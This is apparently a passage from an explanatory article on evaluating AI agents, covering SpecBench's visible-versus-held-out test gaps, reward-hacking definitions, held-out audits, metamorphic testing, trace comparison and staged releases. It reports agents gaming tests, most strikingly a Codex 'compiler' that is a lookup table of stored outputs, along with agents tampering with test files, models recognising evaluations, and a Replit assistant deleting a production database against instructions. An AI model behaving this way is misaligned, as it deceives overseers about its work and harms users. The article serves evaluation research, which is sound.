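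The model then had up to 15 rounds to revise the patch or the test in each of the other 220 cases. That produced 22 more passes, of which 14 (64%) failed the hidden tests. The higher failure rate doesn't prove that revision causes overfitting, because the model's first patch for each of these problems had already failed a test. But the number of problems solved rose by only five, after subtracting two that revision broke, while the number passing the visible tests rose by 22.

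One of these problems concerned how Django, a web framework, displays stored data. The revised patch correctly displayed the one simple value that the visible test checked. But when the patch couldn't convert a value to the standard format, it displayed an empty placeholder, where the hidden test required the value itself.

### SpecBench

*SpecBench*, the May 2026 benchmark whose hidden tests exposed the faults in Claude's C Compiler, looks for the same problem in much larger programs. An agent receives a written specification, some starter code and a suite of visible tests, and has to build the program. Each visible test checks one feature. The held-out tests combine features, as a user would. For a database, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test might ask for all of these in one query. Zhao and colleagues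 then calculate

held-out gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

The 30 tasks range from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. A task has 59 visible tests and 93 held-out tests on average. The reference programs, which pass both suites, range from about 1,500 lines for the parser to about 110,000 for the kernel.

The agents were Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode, an open-source agent, with several other models. Each worked inside an outer loop that ran it many times and decided which version of the program to develop further:

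- **Linear** always continues from the latest version and returns the last one.
- **Autoresearch** also works along a single line but keeps the version with the best visible score.
- **AIDE** explores several branches and usually continues from the version with the best visible score.

In most settings, the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. For Claude Code, the gap between visible and held-out scores averaged 43 to 48 points, depending on which of the three loops it used. With Codex, AIDE gave the best held-out score and Autoresearch the largest gap, but with OpenCode, AIDE gave the largest gap. Even the strongest models had a gap, though it tended to be smaller in models that scored higher on MMLU, a general knowledge exam.

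Larger programs had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. But size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

The largest tasks also have only about one visible test per thousand lines, compared with about ten for the smallest. The trend may therefore have as much to do with thin test suites as with large programs. Comparing tasks with the same number of tests per thousand lines would help settle this.

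The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search. It eventually grew under AIDE and Linear and was fairly flat under Autoresearch. The 90th-percentile gap often grew too. Some early growth is inevitable because a program that passes no tests has a gap of zero. Growth late in the search is more worrying because most programs pass the visible tests by then, so the score used to select among them hardly distinguishes good programs from bad ones.

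### A lookup table and a divided database

The most extreme case is a C compiler that Codex produced under AIDE. Codex compiled the visible test programs with GCC, ran them, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. When its compiler receives a program, it looks the program up in the table and produces code that prints the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

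Earlier in the same search, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE returned the lookup table instead because it scored higher on the visible tests. Codex wrote the cheat, but AIDE would have kept the real compiler if it had selected programs by their held-out scores.

Agents working on the SQL database failed in a more ordinary way, often by writing a separate handler for each command: one to join tables, another to group rows and another to filter groups. Each handler worked when used alone. But if a user joined a table of employees to a table of departments and then grouped the result by department, the grouping code couldn't find the department column, because the joining code had no way to pass it on. One such database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones.

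### Giving the agent better tests

If agents neglect combinations of features because no visible test checks them, adding tests for those combinations should help. Zhao and colleagues first added some tests of combined features, then tests about as hard as the held-out ones. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, but it widened by 25 points on the C compiler and barely moved on several other tasks.

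The researchers suggest that the extra compiler tests made conflicting demands on closely connected code. Chance could also explain much of the change. AIDE's gaps on the compiler task ranged from 0 to 99 points across runs, with a median of 55, so two batches of runs could easily differ by 25 points.

A wider gap between the visible and held-out pass rates doesn't necessarily mean a worse program. If better tests raise the visible pass rate by 30 points and the held-out pass rate by 5, the gap widens by 25 points even though the program has improved. A team that improves its tests should therefore judge the result by the held-out pass rate and use the gap only to see how far the visible score can be trusted.

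### Is the gap reward hacking?

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, meaning that the agent gamed the tests, but their own inspection of the programs suggests otherwise. Deliberate exploits were rare, and features that didn't work together or missed edge cases accounted for much more of the problem. They say the SQL database, for example, was not deliberate reward hacking.

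Other researchers define reward hacking more narrowly. *Countdown-Code* (2026) counts a solution as reward hacking only if a monitoring model finds that the code copies values from the tests or returns hardcoded answers. It states that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not evidence of reward hacking by itself. *EvilGenie* (2025) checked whether three commercial coding agents tampered with the test file on 145 clearly specified problems. Two never changed or deleted it, and the third changed it in 0.7% of cases and deleted it in 3.4%. Reward hacking was much more common on ambiguous problems, but there were only nine.

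The formal definition by Skalse and colleagues fits the lookup table well, because the table scored higher than the real compiler on the visible tests (97% to 53%) and lower on the held-out ones (0% to 43%). The definition doesn't clearly fit the SQL database, since nothing indicates that the agent or the loop chose it over a better one.

The gap also mixes the effect of tuning with the effect of difficulty, because the held-out tests are harder as well as hidden. Suppose each feature of a program works in 90% of situations, and failures are independent. The program would pass 90% of tests that use one feature, but only about 73% of tests that use three (0.9³). This 17-point gap would appear even if the agent never saw a test. A hidden suite of single-feature tests would separate the two effects. Any drop from the visible single-feature tests to the hidden ones would be due to tuning, and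 any further drop on the hidden tests that combine features would be due to difficulty.

A team shouldn't release a database that can't group joined tables, whatever the cause, but it needs to know the cause to decide what to fix. Watching the agent for cheating would have caught the lookup table, but it wouldn't have helped with the database, which needed a better design and tests that combined features.

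Some of the figures are also less precise than they look. The SQL task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth nine points. When the gap fell from 35 points to 9, the change was equivalent to about three tests. A single run can't pass 35% of 11 tests, because three passes make 27% and four make 36%. The 35% may be an average over several runs, or the suite may have changed.

The paper's totals don't add up, either. It reports 2,046 runs, but the figures for the three agents sum to 1,912. The agents' combined hours and costs also fall short of the reported totals, so the table may be missing a row for another agent. The full task list has 31 entries instead of 30. These errors don't affect the two case studies, but they make it unclear which runs and tasks the averages cover.

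### Models that recognise a test

A suite can also mislead if the model recognises a test and behaves differently in it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use, and asked them which were which. The models' scores imply that, given one of each, they would pick out the test 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three commercial developers did best in its family. The study did not measure whether models act differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites some studies that found clear effects on behaviour and others that found small ones. If the refund agent checked identities more carefully in tests than with real customers, adding more tasks of the same kind to the suite would not reveal the difference.

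## Checking a suite against properties it was not built from

To find out what its suite leaves out, a team has to test the agent on held-out properties rather than add more tasks of the same kind. Held-out properties are requirements that nobody used to build the suite or tune the agent. If a version known to be worse fails tests of these properties but passes the suite, the suite has a gap.

### How to run the audit

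For the refund shop, the audit would have five steps:

1. Someone who hasn't seen the suite lists what the agent must and must not do, working from the refund policy, customers' complaints and past incidents.
2. Other people write a check for each requirement and hide the checks from the agent and from anyone who tunes it.
3. The team collects versions of the agent that it knows are worse than the current one, and makes identical copies of the current one.
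4. It runs the suite and the checks on every version, with the same rule for calling a result red.
5. It counts the regressions that only the checks catch.

Complaints and incidents are good sources of requirements because they come from real use. Anthropic's guide suggests turning entries in the bug tracker and support queue into tasks, starting with those that affect users most. In Anthropic's course material, the team responsible for each production incident writes a permanent test for it. If the shop already does this, repeating an old incident exactly would test nothing new, so the auditor should use the requirement behind the incident instead. For example, if the agent once gave a cash refund for a kettle bought on sale, the requirement is that it refunds every sale item in store credit, and the new check could involve a sale toaster that the customer received as a gift.

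Someone other than the suite's builders should write the checks, because the builders are likely to leave out the same things again. Tu and colleagues suspect that a similar blind spot, which they call "solution fixation", causes many benchmark defects, but they didn't test this. At a small shop, the support staff could write the checks, since they know what customers complain about. Anthropic's guide suggests that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a good task, and this test is useful for checks too.

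Hiding the checks takes some care when the agent can read files. In Anthropic's course example, a script deletes the test folder from the agent's working copy of the code.

The shop can get worse versions from old releases it had to roll back and from mutants, such as prompts with one instruction deleted. Neither group is a fair sample of future regressions, because they include only faults that somebody noticed or thought of.

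With 20 worse versions, the results might look like this:

| | Checks red | Checks green |
|---|---|---|
| Suite red | 7 | 2 |
| Suite green | 7 | 4 |

The suite caught nine of the 20 regressions, or 45%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 66%. This estimates the chance of a red result without measuring the four conditions separately, but only for regressions like these 20. For each of the seven regressions that only the checks caught, the shop can find out which condition failed. The checks also missed two regressions that the suite caught.

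Comparing identical copies shows how often the checks raise a false alarm. If one comparison in ten does, about one of the 11 versions the suite missed would be flagged by chance, and most of the seven detections are probably real. If three in ten do, chance could account for three or four of the seven. One pair of copies is too few to tell these cases apart. Even after ten comparisons with no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 26%.

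If the checks take 120 trials, like the suite, running both on one version costs $24 at $0.10 per trial. Testing the 20 worse versions, the current version and ten pairs of copies would take 41 of these runs and cost about $1,000. Writing the checks would probably cost more than running them.

### Four kinds of property for the refund agent

One check is whether an agent handles combined features correctly. Suppose a customer returns two items from one order, a $60 kettle bought on sale and a $30 toaster bought at full price. Under the refund policy, the database should end up with one store credit of $60 and one card refund of $30. An agent that handles each item correctly when it is returned alone may still refund the whole $90 to the card. This check adds no rule to the policy, just as Zhao and colleagues' held-out tests for SpecBench required nothing beyond the specification.

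The best way to check that an agent refuses invalid requests is to test it on pairs of nearly identical requests. If customers have 30 days to return an item, for example, one request arrives on day 30 and the other on day 31. The agent passes only if it refunds the first customer and refuses the second, so an agent that refunds everyone fails, as does one that does nothing. When Anthropic tested web search in Claude's chat product, it found that it needed both cases where the model should search and cases where it shouldn't. Testing only the first kind could have led to a model that searched for almost everything.

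**Nothing else changed.** τ-bench already checks part of this. *Counsel* (2026) describes how it compares the final database with a known goal state and checks that the agent gave the customer any required confirmation. But even comparing the whole database could miss an email to the wrong person, because sending an email may leave no record there. The shop should therefore also log every outgoing message and payment in its test environment and compare them with the expected ones.

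A single failure of this kind can matter more than the agent's average performance. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) mention a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. They measure how often an agent breaks a constraint and how much harm results, but keep both figures out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. The shop could also treat deletions separately, blocking a release if the agent makes any unwanted one.

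**Memory over a long session.** At the start of a chat, the customer asks the agent not to use her work email address, which is the one on file. Forty messages later, the agent issues a refund and sends a confirmation, and the test checks which address it used. The instruction isn't in the order record, so the agent has to remember it from the conversation. The shop should also run a version with only two messages in between, because if the agent fails both, the length of the session isn't the problem.

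A second version of this check should include a long break. If the harness reads the time from a clock that the tester can move forward, a two-hour break takes no time to simulate. But a cache on the model provider's servers would still expire in real time, so at least one trial should include a real wait.

### The same request in different words

Metamorphic testing, which the software engineering researcher T. Y. Chen proposed, can check some properties even if nobody has worked out the right answer. It compares the results of related runs with each other instead of comparing each result with a correct one. The expected connection between the runs is called a metamorphic relation. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a program that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. Replacing a word with a synonym that has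 the same tone shouldn't change the label, whatever the right label is.

Formally, a metamorphic relation over *n* runs is a set

R ⊂ Xⁿ × Yⁿ,

where X is the set of possible inputs and Y the set of possible outputs. The runs satisfy the relation if their inputs and outputs together belong to R. For the refund agent, the simplest relation has two runs. They start from the same database, the customer makes the same request in different words, and the two final databases should match. Other relations predict a change. If the customer returns two $30 toasters instead of one, the refund should double.

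Rewording is worth testing because a fixed suite uses one wording per task. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that anyone relying on such a benchmark implicitly assumes that its results carry over to other wordings. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that can handle "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan".

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) applied this idea to agents on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. A program checked the final state of each run, so agents could take different routes to the right result. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, agents passed 96.9% of runs with the original requests (155 of 160) and 88.1% with altered ones (141 of 160).

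Besides being reworded, the altered requests could contain irrelevant details or a correction in the middle of the task, which makes a task harder even if the goal stays the same, so the drop isn't due to rewording alone. Each of the 20 tasks ran eight times at each level, so a few fragile tasks could account for most of the 14 extra failures. Still, the result shows that an agent can look nearly perfect on one set of requests and clearly worse on a messier set with the same goals.

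To summarise such results, Rabanser and colleagues divide the success rate on reworded requests by the success rate on the originals, and cap the result at 1. Because this ratio compares averages, gains on some tasks can cancel out negative flips on others, so the shop should also count the tasks whose result changed.

Some of those changes will be due to chance, so the shop should also run the original wording twice. Only disagreement beyond what occurs between those two runs is evidence that the wording matters.

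A metamorphic relation can also hold when the agent is wrong. If the agent wrongly pays cash for sale items however the customer words the request, the final databases still match. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) notes that finding no violation doesn't show that a program has no faults. It adds that people usually choose the relations by hand, which requires a good understanding of the program and its purpose. Because rewording can miss errors, the shop should use it to extend checks with known answers, and rely on it alone only where no answer is available.

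### Comparing what the agent did

Trace comparison looks for differences between the records of what two versions of an agent did. Unlike the checks so far, it doesn't start from a written requirement, so it can find changes that nobody thought to test for.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills*, published in May, used it to study skills, the reusable instructions that an agent can load. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did 49 programming tasks once with a skill and once without. For each task, their software compared the two runs as follows:

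1. It turns each log into a list of actions, such as reading a file, writing one or running a command.
2. It divides the list into phases, such as looking around, writing code and testing it.
3. It lines up the phases of the two runs, then matches steps within them where the agent gave similar reasons.
4. It records a difference if the agent worked on another file, wrote different content, got a different result, or did something in only one run.
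5. Fixed rules label the differences by how the skill seems to have influenced the agent. A difference can get several labels or none.

On average, the skills raised the pass rate by only 0.3 percentage points. The same runs contained 696 differences, and the rules attached 522 labels to them. The counts in the table are the published per-task averages multiplied by 49.

| Label | What the agent did with the skill | Zhou and colleagues' view | Count |
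|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural scaffolding | Followed a step it would otherwise have missed | Helpful | 11 |
| Edge-case prompting | Handled a special case that the skill lists | Helpful | 186 |
| Redundant exploration | Did extra work for the same result | Neutral | 42 |
| Surface anchoring | Copied text from the skill that didn't suit the project | Harmful | 184 |
| Concept bleed | Added things the task hadn't asked for | Harmful | 99 |

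About 80% of the labels (415 of 522) were on the 37 tasks where the agent already passed at least 90% of the tests without the skill. Zhou and colleagues call this an evaluation gap, because a score near 100% has almost no room to rise. But those 37 tasks make up 76% of the tasks, so the labels were only slightly concentrated there, averaging 11.2 per task compared with 9.2 on the ten tasks in the middle range.

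The small average also includes changes that offset each other. The pass rate rose by 4 to 18 points on three tasks, fell by 20 points on one, and stayed the same on the other 45.

The labels were a poor guide to which changes in behaviour were harmful. The only task that got worse had nine differences and no labels. Its skill ended with a step called "commit and document", and the agent stopped there instead of validating its work. On the task that improved most, 13 of the 16 labels marked changes as harmful. No person checked the labels against the runs.

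Like Tank and Nama, Zhou and colleagues ran each condition only once, so it isn't clear how many of the 696 differences the skills caused. This is less of a problem for surface anchoring, because the rule requires the copied text to appear in the skill and not in the other run.

The refund shop could apply the method to an old and a new version of its agent, and compare two sets of runs by the old version as a control. It might find that the old agent checked the customer's identity before paying in 118 of 120 trials, and the new one in 96. Every refund could still be correct, because every customer in the suite is who she claims to be. The shop would then know to add a task in which the customer is an impostor.

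Someone still has to decide which differences matter. Anthropic's guide advises against requiring an exact sequence of steps, since agents often find valid approaches that the test's designer didn't expect. A missing identity check matters because the policy requires one. If the new agent only looks up the order before greeting the customer, the shop doesn't need to fix it.

### How held-out checks wear out

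Like the suite, a held-out set of forty situations leaves most possible conversations untested. Because people chose those situations deliberately, passing every check doesn't put a statistical limit on how often the agent fails in real use. This is less of a problem for an audit than for a release decision, because a single regression that only the held-out checks catch shows that the suite has a gap. Finding no such regression is weak evidence that the suite has no gaps.

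More seriously, the checks stop being held out once their results affect development, because engineers then tune the agent to the checks as they did to the suite.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how much held-out data can overstate a predictor's accuracy when the same data was used to build it. Each example had 10,000 random measurements and a label chosen by coin toss, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. The experiment used 10,000 examples for training and held out another 10,000. A simulated analyst looked for measurements that correlated with the label, kept only those that showed the same correlation in the held-out data, and combined the best 500 into a predictor. The predictor's measured accuracy was over 63% on both sets.

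The gap between the two scores was close to zero even though the predictor was worthless. A small gap between visible and held-out tests is therefore reassuring only if the held-out tests are still fresh.

Their remedy, called Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns. If the scores on the training and held-out data are within a set threshold of each other, it returns only the training score. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops returning scores. In the same experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting with a threshold of four percentage points.

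The mathematical guarantee needs far more data than any agent team has. For 100 questions, answers accurate to within five points, 95% confidence and a budget of five, the formula in the proof requires about 28 million held-out examples. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof aren't meant for direct use, and they used looser ones in the experiment.

Their second method is closer to what a small team could do. It reports only whether each version passed, and stops after a set number of failures. If engineers have learned only whether each of 11 earlier releases passed the checks, and at most two failed, there are 1 + 11 + 55 = 67 possible sequences of results. The next version can therefore depend on the checks in at most 67 ways. If fresh checks would wrongly pass any given bad version one time in 10,000, the chance that these reused checks wrongly pass the 12th is at most 67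 in 10,000, or about 0.7%. But if fresh checks would be wrong one time in 20, the bound exceeds 100% and so provides no guarantee.

Engineers can't fix a fault if all they know is that something failed. When the shop shows them a failed check, it should move that check into the regular suite and write a new hidden one for the same requirement. The regular suite then grows with each audit, and engineers still don't see the remaining hidden checks. The main cost of this approach is paying people to keep writing new checks.

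### Whether a judge would do better

*EvilGenie*, the benchmark that gave coding agents opportunities to cheat, compared hidden tests with language model judges as ways to detect cheating. It used 154 hard programming contest problems and hid 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. A solution that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one was suspect. Separately, a language model judged from the problem and the agent's code whether the agent had cheated.

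The judges did better than the hidden tests. On the clearly specified problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and had no known misses. Of 14 solutions that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones, four were honest attempts that were too slow or overlooked a special case. Three solutions by Claude Code passed both sets of tests without solving the problem, using shortcuts such as always giving the most common answer for large inputs.

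This is an argument against using hidden tests to detect cheating, but a weaker one against using them to find regressions. The four honest failures were false alarms about cheating, but the hidden tests were right that the programs didn't work. EvilGenie's hidden tests were also selected at random from the same set as the visible ones, so they probably shared the same gaps, whereas the audit's checks come from different people and sources.

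The evidence for the judges is also limited. Human reviewers confirmed only 12 cases of cheating in the 308 solutions used to compare the judges, and GPT-5 missed two of those, both on a problem with a faulty test. The reviewers checked only a sample of the solutions that nothing had flagged, so there could be other misses. Contest solutions are short, and *EvilGenie* cites another study in which judges did much worse on problems from real software projects. The shop could reasonably use a judge to look for special-case code or suspicious instructions in a prompt, and use the checks to test whether customers get the right refund.

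### Real use as the last check

No audit can anticipate everything customers do, so real use is the last held-out check. To limit the damage from a bad version, a team can release each update in stages, perhaps to 5% of customers, then 25%, then everyone. The first group is called a canary group. The wait before each expansion, called a soak period, gives slow faults time to appear.

The shop should assign customers to the canary group at random, because volunteers may be more patient or more skilled than other customers. It should also keep each customer on one version, because switching versions could hide a fault that appears when a customer returns after a break. Comparing the canary group with customers who use the old version on the same days helps the shop avoid blaming the new version for the effects of a busy holiday.

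Small groups reveal only large problems quickly. If the shop has 1,000 customers a day and 2% normally complain, the time it needs for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in complaints is roughly:

| Complaint rate with the new version | 5% on the new version | 50% on the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 47 days | 8 days |
| 10% | 2 days | Less than 1 day |

The soak period also has to be longer than a fault takes to show. If a customer waits ten days before asking where her refund is, a two-day soak won't reveal the fault, however large the group.

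User reports can reveal problems that nobody anticipated, and they come with real examples. But Anthropic's guide describes them as sparse, self-selected, skewed towards severe problems, and seldom clear about the cause. They also tend to miss errors that benefit the user. A customer who gets cash for a sale item instead of store credit has no reason to complain, so the complaint rate may even fall.

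Reading transcripts can catch mistakes that customers don't report. If 2% of sessions involve a sale item, a random sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one. For a situation that occurs in 0.2% of sessions, the chance is only 18%. The shop can improve its chances by choosing unusual sessions, but then it can't use the sample to estimate the overall failure rate. Whoever reads the transcripts also needs the payment record to confirm each refund.

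Privacy limits how much anyone can read, as Anthropic found when investigating its server bugs. Some of the audit's checks can run on live records without a person reading any conversation. For example, a program can count cash refunds for sale items every night. If 2% of the shop's 1,000 daily requests involve sale items, a 5% canary group would produce about one such refund a day, so the shop would probably notice within a few days. But these checks catch only faults that somebody has already written a rule for.

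### Production signals or offline suites

The case for relying mainly on production is that it tests the real product on real requests, with the servers, caches and long sessions customers use, and nobody has to guess which situations matter. An offline suite takes work to build and maintain, and it can stop matching what customers do. In the documented cases at OpenAI and Anthropic, users' complaints revealed most of the problems the companies' tests had missed.

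One argument against relying on production to find faults is that customers have already met a fault by the time it shows up there. Production traffic also comes without correct answers to check against, so the team has to rely on substitutes such as customer ratings, which misled OpenAI about GPT-4o. A/B tests compare only versions already released to users, and according to Anthropic's guide, they can take days or weeks and reveal little about why a result changed. An offline suite can test thousands of situations before anyone is affected, including rare ones that a canary group might not meet for months.

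The better choice depends on the fault. If each wrong cash refund costs the shop $60, finding the problem through a 5% canary group costs about $60 a day, which may be cheaper than testing for every mistake of that size in advance. If the agent shows one customer another's address, the shop can't undo it, so it should test for that fault offline even if it expects the fault to be rare. Offline tests are also safer for mistakes that customers like or don't notice.

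To check whether it has the balance right, a team can use two measures suggested in Anthropic's course material: the number of regressions caught before release compared with the number found in production, and the time each incident takes to become a test. If the shop caught 12 regressions before release and found 4 afterwards, it caught 75% of those it knows about. Neither number includes regressions that nobody has noticed, so the true share is probably lower.
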